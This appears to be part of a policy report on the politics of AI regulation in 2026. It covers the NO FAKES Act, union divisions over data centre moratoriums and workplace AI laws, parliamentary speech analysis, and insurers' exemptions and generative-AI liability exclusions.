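The Senate Judiciary Committee approved S.4591 in June 2026 by voice vote, which doesn't record each senator's position. The Motion Picture Association and several news outlets called the approval unanimous, but Roll Call reports that Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Padilla thought the new version was much better than the old one but still wanted to make sure that its duties were suitably tailored for video game developers, music streaming services and platforms of all sizes that host users' posts.

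The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill outright. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls it "another layer of internet censorship" that misses the real privacy harms of AI replicas. She wrote this three weeks after the sponsors added the counter-notification procedure, so that concession did not win over her organisation. NetChoice, which usually represents companies rather than their users, predicts that platforms will remove lawful videos to be safe.

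The sponsors reply that the bill exempts parody, news, criticism and documentaries, and that users can now contest the removal of their posts. Coons calls it a "real compromise". Blackburn describes it as a tool against scams that would be illegal offline.

The sponsors have a good answer to the charge that the bill would outlaw satire, but a weaker one to the charge that platforms would take satire down. If a senator's office complains about an AI video mocking the senator, a platform that leaves it up may owe a large sum if it has misjudged the exemption. If it removes the video, it loses one post. To get the video restored, the poster has to find a notary, send a home address to the senator's office and agree to face a federal lawsuit, and the platform may still not restore it. Most people would give up. An amendment that required platforms to restore material and dropped the notary requirement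 would answer much of the objection without changing the right itself.

On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but lets any one senator block it. Cruz objected on free speech grounds, asking whether the law might cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI videos that President Trump posts, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons answered that the bill had been through hearings, technical review and a committee vote, and that no other AI bill was as ready to pass.

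The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 24 June and could still come up for an ordinary vote despite Cruz's objection. That would take floor time and probably 60 votes. In late November the head of Creative Artists Agency, a large talent agency, was still asking Congress to act (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will need a fifth version, without Tillis, who is leaving the Senate.

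### Was it brokerage?

No law has passed, so the studios have not yet brokered or weakened one. Most of their exemptions were already in the 2023 draft before Sheffner testified, and he thanked the sponsors for them. The 2024 bill included his main drafting changes and had the studios' support, but it died without a committee vote. The 2025 version did no better, which suggests that the studios' support did little to advance the legislation.

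The main changes in 2026 were to how the bill treats people who post videos and the services that carry them. Padilla's comments suggest that those changes mattered to at least one doubtful senator. The studios' consent may well have been necessary, since few senators want to pass an entertainment bill over Hollywood's objections, but it wasn't enough. Platforms and their users supplied the remaining support, or made demands that the sponsors had to meet.

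The charge that the bill was diluted is also weak. Without exemptions for biographies and parody, the bill would have restricted more uses, but a court would probably have struck down part of it. The studios asked to exclude the dead, which would have weakened the bill more, but the sponsors refused.

People outside entertainment would gain something too, because the right belongs to everyone. The bill's supporters include the American Medical Association and RAINN, an organisation that helps victims of sexual violence. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, gives the example of a Baltimore school's athletic director who faked a recording of the principal making racist remarks. Under the bill, the principal could have had the recording removed and sued for damages. But police arrested the athletic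 director without the bill, and a law that Cruz sponsored already covers sexual deepfakes. A lawsuit is also of little use against a scammer nobody can find. The clearest gain for ordinary people would be a quick way to have a damaging fake taken down when it is neither sexual nor criminal.

The bill would do very little about the safety of AI systems themselves. It does not require frontier developers to test their models or report accidents. It covers only products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, so a general-purpose model that can also clone a voice would mostly fall outside it. OpenAI and IBM have endorsed the bill, which would place little burden on them.

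The NO FAKES Act could still affect safety rules indirectly, if it were used to win support for limits on state AI laws. In June 2026 Blackburn's office said that she was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine the act and protections for children with federal preemption of some state AI laws. As with her earlier draft, the studios and the actors would have had a reason to back the whole package, including its limits on state AI laws. Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate, and it did not advance. Sponsors of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws had similarly offered an exemption for state laws protecting people's likenesses.

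## Why are unions on both sides?

For unions, unlike film studios, the gains and losses from AI mostly go to different people. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reported in late October that unions like the work data centres bring but dislike that AI could replace other jobs. Construction workers build the data centres, while nurses, teachers and flight attendants worry about how employers will use the AI that runs in them. Many of their unions belong to the AFL-CIO, so a lawmaker who asks what labour wants can get opposite answers.

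### What the building trades have at stake

The building trades are the unions of electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and other construction workers. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) gives figures from some of their local bodies. An official of the trades council in Columbus, Ohio, estimated that data centres account for at least 40% of its members' work hours, and a Washington-area local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) put its share at 50% or more. Data centres also need power plants, and a boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200.

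These are officials' own estimates, from places where companies are building a lot. The national share is much smaller. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) cites a Census Bureau report that puts data centres at 2.3% of American construction spending. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) gives a share of nearly 30% and attributes it to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2.3% figure is more plausible, because Bloomberg Law also reports data centre spending of $50 billion, and total American construction spending is a little over $2 trillion a year. The 30% figure may describe a narrower category of building.

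Nobody knows how much data centre construction work goes to union members. Just under 11% of American construction workers belong to a union. A survey by a contractors' association suggested that the union share on data centres was probably about a third, as in other commercial building. The pipefitters' union, the United Association, says its members work on more than 90% of data centre projects. Both claims could be true, since a site can have union pipefitters and a mostly non-union workforce.

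Critics often say that these jobs are temporary, and on single projects most of them are. A data centre planned for a closed paper mill in Jay, Maine, would have needed more than 800 construction workers but only about 100 permanent staff. Jason Shedlock, who heads Maine's building trades council, told Plautz that critics misunderstand the trade: "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs." A pause in building therefore deprives his members of the next few jobs as well as the first.

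In return, the trades give companies public support, which is hard to buy. At public meetings on data centres, Levy found, union representatives are sometimes the only people in a packed room who speak in favour. Mike Monroe, chief of staff at North America's Building Trades Unions, the trades' umbrella body, counts this as part of what his members offer developers. "It's helpful to have us in the room," he told Bloomberg Law.

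### A construction ban as a lever for AI safety

The unions' sharpest disagreement is over the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists nine House cosponsors. The bill would stop companies from building or expanding data centres anywhere in the country until Congress passed laws ensuring that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in its economic gains, and that it does not raise electricity prices or damage communities and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without equivalent laws.

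The bill is therefore an AI safety bill that halts construction to give companies a reason to want Congress to regulate AI. But the halt puts building workers' jobs at risk. Their work would stop on the day the bill took effect and resume only when Congress passed a general AI law, which it has never managed to do. An electrician who wants AI regulated still has good reason to oppose this bill.

Fewer unions back the bill than its publicity might suggest. National Nurses United has formally endorsed it. Its co-president, Jamie Brown, says that hospital executives are using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing levels, override nurses' clinical judgment and monitor them at work. The professors' union, the AAUP, has also endorsed the bill, citing job losses, intellectual property theft and universities signing contracts with AI firms without a clear educational purpose. It says there is no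 need to choose between good union jobs and democratic oversight.

The flight attendants' position is less clear. Their president, Sara Nelson, told Bloomberg Law in June that "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place", but her union had not formally endorsed the bill. Truthout (2026) listed the union among the bill's backers in August. Of the roughly half a dozen union leaders who stood beside Sanders at a press conference in April, only Nelson and the nurses' representative explicitly supported a slowdown.

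The public employees' union, AFSCME, has taken a position in between. Its resolution *Data Centers* (2026), which delegates approved in August, opposes subsidies for data centres and asks for prevailing wages, local hiring and registered apprenticeships where companies do build. It also says that the union and its affiliates "should consider supporting" state and local construction moratoriums. AFSCME's members work for the governments that lose tax revenue to the subsidies, and some work for public water systems that the union fears governments will privatise because of data centres.

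Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. The article is roughly right about who opposes data centres, but it overstates white-collar support for a national moratorium. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), with nearly 2 million members, does not support the moratorium, even though its affiliate, the AAUP, does. AFT president Randi Weingarten told reporters in May, "At this point, we are deferring to the AFL-CIO."

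### What happened in the states

Congress has not passed the moratorium, so the best evidence of what unions can do comes from state legislatures. In 2026, several of them considered bills whose terms changed while unions were following them. If a union switches sides when one clause changes, that clause is the likely reason.

Maine's L.D. 307 began as a bill to set up a council to study data centres. Cuddy, in *Maine Labor Climate Council testimony in support of LD 307*, supported it on behalf of 16 private and public sector unions, but reminded legislators that construction was "one of the last refuges" where someone with only a high school diploma could earn a good wage. After the hearing, lawmakers added a ban on state and local permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, and unions then withdrew their support.

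The bill passed anyway, by 79 votes to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She wrote that a moratorium was appropriate, but that this one failed to exempt the Jay project, which had strong local support (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). She said she would have signed the bill with that exemption. She named the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce among those who had asked for it, and did not mention unions.

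Both chambers had considered and rejected a process for granting exemptions, according to News From The States. After the veto, the House voted 72 to 65 to override it, about 20 votes short of the required two-thirds, The Maine Monitor reports. By Mills's account, exempting one building would have given Maine a statewide moratorium. That exemption would have been brokerage in the strict sense, and the bill's supporters turned it down. The unions' change of side shows what they objected to, but they didn't stop the bill in the legislature and can't be shown to have caused the veto.

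In Colorado, State Senator Cathy Kipp moved towards the unions' position, but they still opposed her. Her bill, SB26-102, would have made large data centres pay the full cost of their power, hold public hearings and fit within the state's greenhouse gas targets. A rival bill from Representative Alex Valdez offered tax exemptions lasting 20 to 30 years to companies that invested at least $250 million. Unions representing electricians and pipefitters wanted incentives, but Valdez couldn't find the votes and killed his bill on 7 May, six days before the session ended.

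Kipp spent the weekend rewriting her bill. She added two 15-year tax exemptions a year from 2029 to 2034, and companies would compete for them on clean energy, job quality and community benefits. She also added a way to make the winners hire union workers. She circulated the text at about ten on Sunday night, 10 May. *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?* (Best, 2026) recounts that she arrived on Monday morning believing she had the votes, and met labour representatives lobbying other legislators against her. That afternoon she asked the committee to shelve the bill, and it did so unanimously.

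Kipp blames the unions. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," she told Plautz, adding that the bill could never have passed without labour. Nate Bernstein, who runs a coalition of unions called Climate Jobs Colorado, replied that the bill would have made Colorado the hardest state to build in and could have pushed projects into Wyoming, where they might burn fossil fuels. Best also found opposition from county governments, which thought the bill intruded on their power over land use, and from people in the utility sector, who objected to matching clean energy with demand hour by hour. Several participants said there wasn't enough time. Labour groups also felt that environmentalists had shut them out of rewriting the bill after a March hearing, though Kipp says her side talked to them throughout.

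The unions probably weren't the only cause of the bill's failure, but their refusal is informative because Kipp had offered them so much. Her twelve exemptions in six years would have subsidised at most twelve projects. The unions were comparing this with the unlimited exemptions in Valdez's bill, or with whatever they might get in 2027. Kipp has already said that her next bill will include incentives. So the unions' refusal leaves Colorado without incentives or new safeguards for a year, but gives them a better starting position for the next negotiation.

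A Republican on the committee, Byron Pelton, said he was puzzled that unions opposed AI but wanted incentives for data centres. He compared them to trees "voting for an ax because it had a wooden handle". The remark is unfair to electricians, whose jobs AI doesn't threaten in any obvious way. It better describes the labour movement as a whole, which includes both workers who gain jobs from data centres and workers who may lose theirs to AI.

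The trades have backed data-centre rules that set conditions on wages and jobs. In New Jersey, the carpenters' union lobbied for a bill that makes tax breaks for data centres depend on wage or labour standards, and lawmakers moved it quickly. Plautz reported in June that several bills on energy and costs had little chance there without labour's support. Twelve other states already tie their incentives to wages or labour conditions. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro wrote his proposed standards with union leaders. The standards would require developers to submit training plans, pay prevailing wages and create at least 200 construction jobs.

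Shapiro's standards included more than labour terms, and in August he signed an executive order tightening the rules for developers. But Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator, told Levy that she struggled to win colleagues over to her own bill while a union-backed alternative, which she considers weaker, was available. If her bill would otherwise have passed, this is a case of dilution. She is not a neutral judge, though, and developers would have opposed her bill anyway.

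Unions also helped to stop bills in Illinois, including one that would have required data centres to supply their own energy. Governor JB Pritzker wanted to suspend tax incentives for new data centres for two years, but legislators left that out of the budget after the operating engineers' union and others resisted. Weeks later the state enacted SB 315, its safety law for frontier developers, which regulates the models themselves and doesn't eliminate construction jobs. In this case at least, the trades' influence over what companies build and where has not prevented such rules.

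### The federation in the middle

The AFL-CIO represents nearly 15 million workers in 65 unions, and at its June 2026 convention it needed a position on AI that all of them could accept. In the resulting document, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), the federation accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of unleashing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies" and sets out eight principles, including stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. None of the eight deals specifically with catastrophic accidents involving frontier models.

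According to Bloomberg Law, the federation demanded that companies use union labour on data centres and pay their share of energy and water costs. Its president, Liz Shuler, said the convention had debated the issue and united behind having both jobs and safeguards. When Semafor's Eleanor Mueller suggested that Shuler would not support something like a moratorium, Shuler answered "No."

Although each of its unions could block a common position, the AFL-CIO took one on how companies should build and rejected any general limit on whether they may. That suits the electricians. It gives the nurses guardrails at work but not the means they chose to get them. Nelson said the resolution fell short and that the unions needed to meet and discuss how AI affected each of their industries. The teachers' union is large and might have gone either way, but it defers to the federation, so the compromise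 also keeps it from joining the nurses.

The trades have also pressed their case outside their convention. In May an IBEW memo urged members to lobby Congress against any ban on data centre construction and for strong labour standards instead. Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that some construction unions have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data centre projects, and have broken with longtime allies to back candidates who favour them. Such threats matter most to Democrats, who rely on unions for money and volunteers and on environmentalists and progressives for much of the rest of their support.

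Delegates told elected leaders in June that they could stand with Big Tech or with working people, "but you can't do both." In September five construction unions joined OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, the data centre operator QTS and the Japanese company SoftBank in a new campaign group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance will start in seven states, including Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. The alliance wants to work with officials on data centre standards in 2027, and hopes in return to head off construction moratoriums.

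This is an understandable strategic concession by the companies. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted data centres until he halted new approvals in August. The group's own poll in Ohio found that 67% of people viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably, but that favourable views outnumbered unfavourable ones when developers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The unions are compromising less, because they would want labour standards even without the threat of a ban. The threat also makes companies more willing to grant them.

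### Does company money soften unions?

Some union activists have a simpler explanation, that AI companies are paying for labour's caution. Three arrangements have attracted most of the attention. In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced a partnership in which the company would share information about AI with labour leaders and consider workers' views when developing it. In 2025 the AFT announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026 the building trades' umbrella body and OpenAI announced they would work together on labour standards and apprenticeships for data centres.

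If the money softened unions, they should have asked lawmakers for less after receiving it. The public record allows a rough comparison.

| Union body | Before or at the time of the deal | Since the deal |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO (Microsoft, 2023) | A 2019 commission called for workers to bargain over new technology | Demands laws on workplace AI in every state; opposes a construction moratorium |
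| AFT (academy, 2025) | Weingarten sees "tremendous promise but huge challenges" in AI | Demands a tax on AI profits and limits on AI in schools; declines to back the moratorium |
| Building trades (OpenAI, 2026) | Already supporting data centre projects, as in Pennsylvania in 2025 | Lobby against bans; five unions campaign alongside OpenAI |

The teachers' demands became harsher in July 2026, a year after the academy's launch, when delegates adopted AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of what it demands would cost the academy's funders money. It calls for a "substantial" tax on technology corporations, AI-driven profits and data centre operations. It also calls for binding limits on carbon emissions and water use, and a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. It opposes AI tools that pupils use directly in elementary schools, and wants schools to exclude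 any supplier that fails the union's safety and privacy standards.

But the union also promises in the resolution to promote the academy as a "trusted, educator-led initiative", without mentioning who paid for it. The same resolution calls for research on AI's effects that is free from "corporate influence or industry funding", and the union could reasonably apply that standard to training too. Its lobbyists can also neglect a demanding resolution after delegates pass it, so the union's legislative work over the next year or two will be better evidence than the text.

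Members have criticised the arrangement on other grounds. Lois Weiner, a writer and teacher union activist, told Truthout that leaders made these decisions "without informed debate with union members". Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and officer of an AFT local in California, thinks the national union has since put too much effort into helping teachers adapt to AI and too little into organising them to resist its misuse. Critics also point to Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who first proposed the academy. He wrote that if it learned how to train teachers to use AI, "maybe we can figure it out for other occupations."

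Weingarten replies that AI is coming to classrooms anyway, and that the choice is whether teachers or companies decide how to use it. She says she took the idea of union-run training from other unions, such as the carpenters, which have long offered it. Such training is close to what Olson thought keeps large groups alive, a benefit members can't get elsewhere. Company money for training might therefore matter even if it changes no lobbying positions. A union that depends on sponsors for one of its main services has more to lose from a quarrel with them, and its members may come to think of AI as something to learn rather than something to bargain over. Griffey's complaint is about this kind of change, which a comparison of resolutions would miss.

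The partnership with Microsoft hardly seems to have restrained the AFL-CIO's language. Shuler joined Sanders in April and called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. Nor is the partnership needed to explain why the federation refused to support a moratorium, since the building trades would have resisted one anyway. It may have had more influence on the federation's demands, because the call for workers to have a voice in AI research closely resembles what Microsoft had offered. But unions had wanted a say over technology long before 2023, so they could have influenced Microsoft's offer instead.

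The trades had taken OpenAI's side before they made a deal with it. In June 2025, nine months before the agreement, the head of Pennsylvania's building trades council stood with Shapiro and Amazon when they announced $20 billion of data centres. The most important thing the companies offer the trades is work. The academy's $23 million comes to about $12 for each AFT member, while data centres provide half of an electrician's hours in the Washington area. Company grants, such as Google's $10 million for training electricians, help the trades supply workers and may make them more willing to campaign, but don't explain which side the trades are on.

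Mark McManus, the pipefitters' president, rejects the charge that his union has sold itself to the richest companies in the world. He told Levy that if his members refused to build data centres, "the data centers would still be getting built." But he also says they work on more than 90% of the projects. If that is so, and companies are as short of skilled workers as they say, a refusal would at least delay construction. He is probably right that it wouldn't stop it, since most construction workers don't belong to a union, and his members would lose wages while non-union contractors took over.

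Jacobin argues that the trades should use this position to demand more from AI companies on safety, job protection and profit sharing. So far the trades' published demands concern who does the building and on what terms. It would be new for a union to ask OpenAI for something like independent safety audits in exchange for its support at a zoning meeting, and it would help the safety coalition considerably. But the union's officers would have to explain to members why they had used their bargaining power on audits instead of pay. In November the organiser Stephen Lerner went further in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), calling on the whole labour movement to join that fight. Neither proposal has found much support among the trades.

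### Rules for automated bosses

Unions agree more easily about automated management, in which software schedules, monitors, rates or disciplines workers. Limits on it don't eliminate any union members' jobs, and drivers, nurses, warehouse workers and teachers can all imagine working under it. But these limits burden nearly every large employer, so unions face opposition from across the economy, not only from the AI industry.

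California's SB 7 was the main test. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced it in the 2025 session with the backing of the state's labour federation, and its supporters called it the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to tell workers in writing when they used automated systems to make decisions about their jobs. It would also have barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone, and required a human reviewer to look at other evidence when a decision was based mainly on the software's output.

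The legislature passed the bill in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He said he shared the concern about misuse but that the notice requirements were too broad and would cover even harmless tools. He also wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked. Newsom had already vetoed two other labour-backed bills, in 2023 and 2024, that the Teamsters wanted in order to keep human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks.

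Narrower laws have done better. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and required them to give notice when they use it in hiring, promotion or dismissal. That law extends existing civil rights law to a new tool. SB 7 would have given workers a new right not to be managed by software, at least in the most serious decisions, so employers had more reason to resist it.

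Unions are still pushing for legislation. Shuler told Mueller that state legislatures are "where the game is", because little is happening in Washington. The AFL-CIO set out its principles on workplace AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in October, the same month as Newsom's veto. It wants rules that employers can't cheaply ignore, and bargaining before companies introduce a system. In June 2026 the head of the Massachusetts federation, Chrissy Lynch, dismissed a newer executive order on AI from Newsom as more research when workers needed action, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*.

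Unions turn to contracts when they can't get a law, as the actors and writers did in 2023. The AAUP says that faculty unions have blocked some universities' purchases of AI products and written protections into their agreements. This works for people who have a union, but most American workers don't, and a union with a good contract has less need to keep lobbying for everyone else. Nobody has shown that unions have stopped lobbying for this reason, but licences made a similar defection possible for the studios.

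### How labour's parties talk about AI

Many countries have a party tied to labour, and one might expect these parties to argue for restraint. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, tested whether they do, using more than 1.5 million speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress. They found 19,411 speeches containing terms connected with AI and automation, then used a language model to identify the 5,317 that linked the technology to work. The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done. On 538 speeches coded by hand, the model agreed with the researcher about relevance 97.8% of the time.

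Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were about enabling and investing in AI, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training and only 2.3% about compensating workers who lose out. Liberal, conservative and Christian democratic parties spoke mainly of opportunity. So did radical-right parties, although earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them. Nearly nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat.

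Social democrats, the party family historically closest to organised labour, fell in the middle. They spoke of threat and opportunity about equally often, and on balance favoured enabling AI over restricting it. Chueri and Törnberg found that social democrats who described a threat generally asked for regulation, while those who described an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. A British Labour speech from 2025 accepted that AI would displace workers and offered free training, whereas an Australian Labor speech from 2026 asked for tighter limits to protect workers. This split looks much like the one between the electricians and the nurses, though the study didn't examine what unions had told these parties.

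Holding office also seems to matter. Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year. A labour party in government has to grow the economy and pay for hospitals, so it may want data centres for much the same reasons a governor does. But the comparison can't show that holding office changes parties' views, since voters may also elect parties that already sound optimistic about AI.

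The speeches that asked for regulation dealt with some workers far more than others. Copyright and the protection of creative and media industries made up 36.1% of them, and safeguards against job loss 27.2%. Algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight, the concerns behind SB 7, together made up 13.0%. Film companies, record labels and performers have a specific complaint and the means to press it, while the workers whom software schedules and monitors are spread across industries. Chueri and Törnberg caution that speeches are not laws, and that visible job losses could quickly change how parties talk. AI and work still took up well under 1% of parliamentary debate in early 2026.

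## Do insurers push for AI safety or for their own exemption?

Insurers use a great deal of software to decide whom to cover, what to charge and which claims to pay, so AI bills often put new duties on them. But they also pay for other companies' accidents, some of which AI will cause, and several scholars hope insurers will use that position to make AI companies more careful.

### Software that refuses claims

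California's SB 1120, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, is the best-known law on health insurers' use of AI. It bars health plans from letting an algorithm deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified health professional has to make that decision, though plans may still automate approvals. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025.

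State insurance regulators chose a milder approach. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts rules for states to copy. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. NAIC (2023) expects every insurer to have a written programme for managing its AI, make senior managers answerable to the board for it, and check the systems it buys from vendors. A commissioner investigating an insurer can ask to see all of this.

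The bulletin puts no new limit on what an insurer may decide. It rests on existing laws about unfair trade practices, claims handling and rates, and it counts a decision as an "adverse consumer outcome" only if the decision breaks those laws. Insurers also decide how strict their controls are, based on their own assessment of the risk. The bulletin does give commissioners more documents to ask for when they investigate unfair refusals.

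Officials from 15 states drafted the NAIC's AI bulletin for insurers and released three versions for comment, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*. They were still arguing at the meeting that adopted it (the trade site InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*), and the final version deliberately leaves "bias" and "harm" undefined. The bulletin "carries no authority" of its own (InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*), so each state has to issue it separately. By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had done so, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance (NAIC (2026)). A legal analysis on Mondaq from spring 2025 found no sign yet of significant enforcement.

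### How Colorado exempted its insurers

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first American law to put broad duties on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats some groups unfairly. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, four weeks before the session ended. In the original text, Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), the clause on companies' other legal obligations exempted AI systems approved by the Food and Drug Administration but did not exempt insurers, who would have answered to both the attorney general and the state's insurance division.

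The insurers had a reasonable complaint, because a 2021 state law already made them test their data and models for unfair discrimination and correct any they found. On 4 May a House committee adopted the clause they wanted. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), an insurer is "in full compliance" with the AI Act if it is "subject to" the 2021 law, and so is a company that develops AI for an insurer. That wording is generous, because an insurer that broke the 2021 law would still be subject to it and so would comply with the AI Act, although the insurance commissioner could act against the insurer.

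The law firm Hall & Evans lobbied on the bill for Chubb, Cigna, Travelers and other insurers. In its *2024 Session of the Colorado General Assembly* (2024), the firm wrote that it and other insurance lobbyists had "succeeded in exempting most of the insurance industry". Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their successes, but Colorado's lobbying records support this claim. Unlike federal records, these records show each client's position on a bill, and FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces them with dates.

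| Client | Position before 4 May | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm | Amending, from 16 April | Monitoring, from 5 May |
| Cigna | Amending, from 11 April | Monitoring, from 6 May |
| American Council of Life Insurers | Amending, from 15 April | Monitoring, from 7 May |
| America's Health Insurance Plans | Amending, from 15 April | Both monitoring and amending, from 7 May |
| Colorado Association of Health Plans | Amending, from 15 April | Still amending |
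| National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies | One lobbyist opposing, another amending | No change |

The dates are consistent with the clause having moved the insurers, but they don't prove that it alone did. The state's AFL-CIO, which had no obvious stake in the clause, went from opposing the bill to seeking to amend it on 4 May and to monitoring it two days later. Lobbyists may also soften their positions once a bill looks certain to pass. In return for the clause, the insurers became neutral. None of them registered as a supporter, though the consumer group Consumer Reports did.

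The clause looks like mild dilution. The Senate had passed the bill the day before the committee adopted the clause, and Democrats held the House by 46 seats to 19, so the sponsors could probably have passed the bill without it. But they had little time, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations even about the version he signed, so a determined campaign by insurers might have killed the bill. The dilution was mild because a comparable law already applied to insurers. When the clause passed, the insurance division had written detailed rules only for life insurers, but it extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025, before the AI Act was due to take effect.

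### What insurers kept in 2026

In May 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration and the xAI lawsuit, Colorado replaced its AI act before anyone had to comply with it. The new law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the annual impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's part in it within 30 days, let them correct wrong data, and offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable".

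The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about insurance, including claims. But it treats insurers subject to the 2021 law as compliant "in the practice of insurance", so only their decisions about their own employees and job applicants remain covered. Health insurers have a second exemption as organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Such organisations generally need only tell patients that they use advanced technologies.

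Under Colorado's new AI law, someone whom software turns down for a loan will be able to ask for a person to reconsider, but someone whom it turns down for car insurance won't. The insurance commissioner may write rules about notices to policyholders but doesn't have to. The exemption began as protection against duplicate rules, but it has left insurers with lighter duties to explain their decisions than banks or employers have under the AI law. Insurers still have to test their models for discrimination, which the new law doesn't require of other companies.

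Legislators passed the replacement in two weeks, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The margins suggest that the sponsors had votes to spare, but they don't show that the insurers' exemption was unnecessary, because the bill already included it.

### How an AI exclusion works

Insurers' other stake in AI comes from the policies they sell. Most American businesses have a general liability policy, which pays when the business harms someone else. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and copying a rival's slogan in an advertisement. Older policies don't mention AI, so they may pay for harm it causes as they would for any other harm, which the trade calls "silent" cover. According to the law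 firm Fenwick, this left everyone unsure what was covered, and insurers are now settling the question, more often by excluding AI than by expressly including it.

An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from a policy. Many insurers take theirs from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk that drafts standard wording. In 2025 ISO filed new exclusions for generative AI with state regulators, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026 (PropertyCasualty360 (2025)). Insurers can choose among three forms:

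- **CG 40 47** removes generative AI from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- **CG 40 48** removes it from Coverage B only.
- **CG 35 08** removes it from separate policies for injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for Coverage B, removes coverage for injury "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's products form uses the same phrase to exclude bodily injury and property damage. The definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Verisk based this definition on ones from government sources and the NAIC, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, the independent agents' association.

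Suppose a furniture shop has a general liability policy, and nothing else in the policy affects the claims below.

| Claim against the shop | No AI exclusion | CG 40 48 | CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool writes the shop an advertisement that copies a rival's slogan | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| An employee writes the same advertisement | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| The shop's chatbot gives a customer bad assembly advice, and the wardrobe falls on her | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay |
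| A customer trips over a rug | Pays | Pays | Pays |

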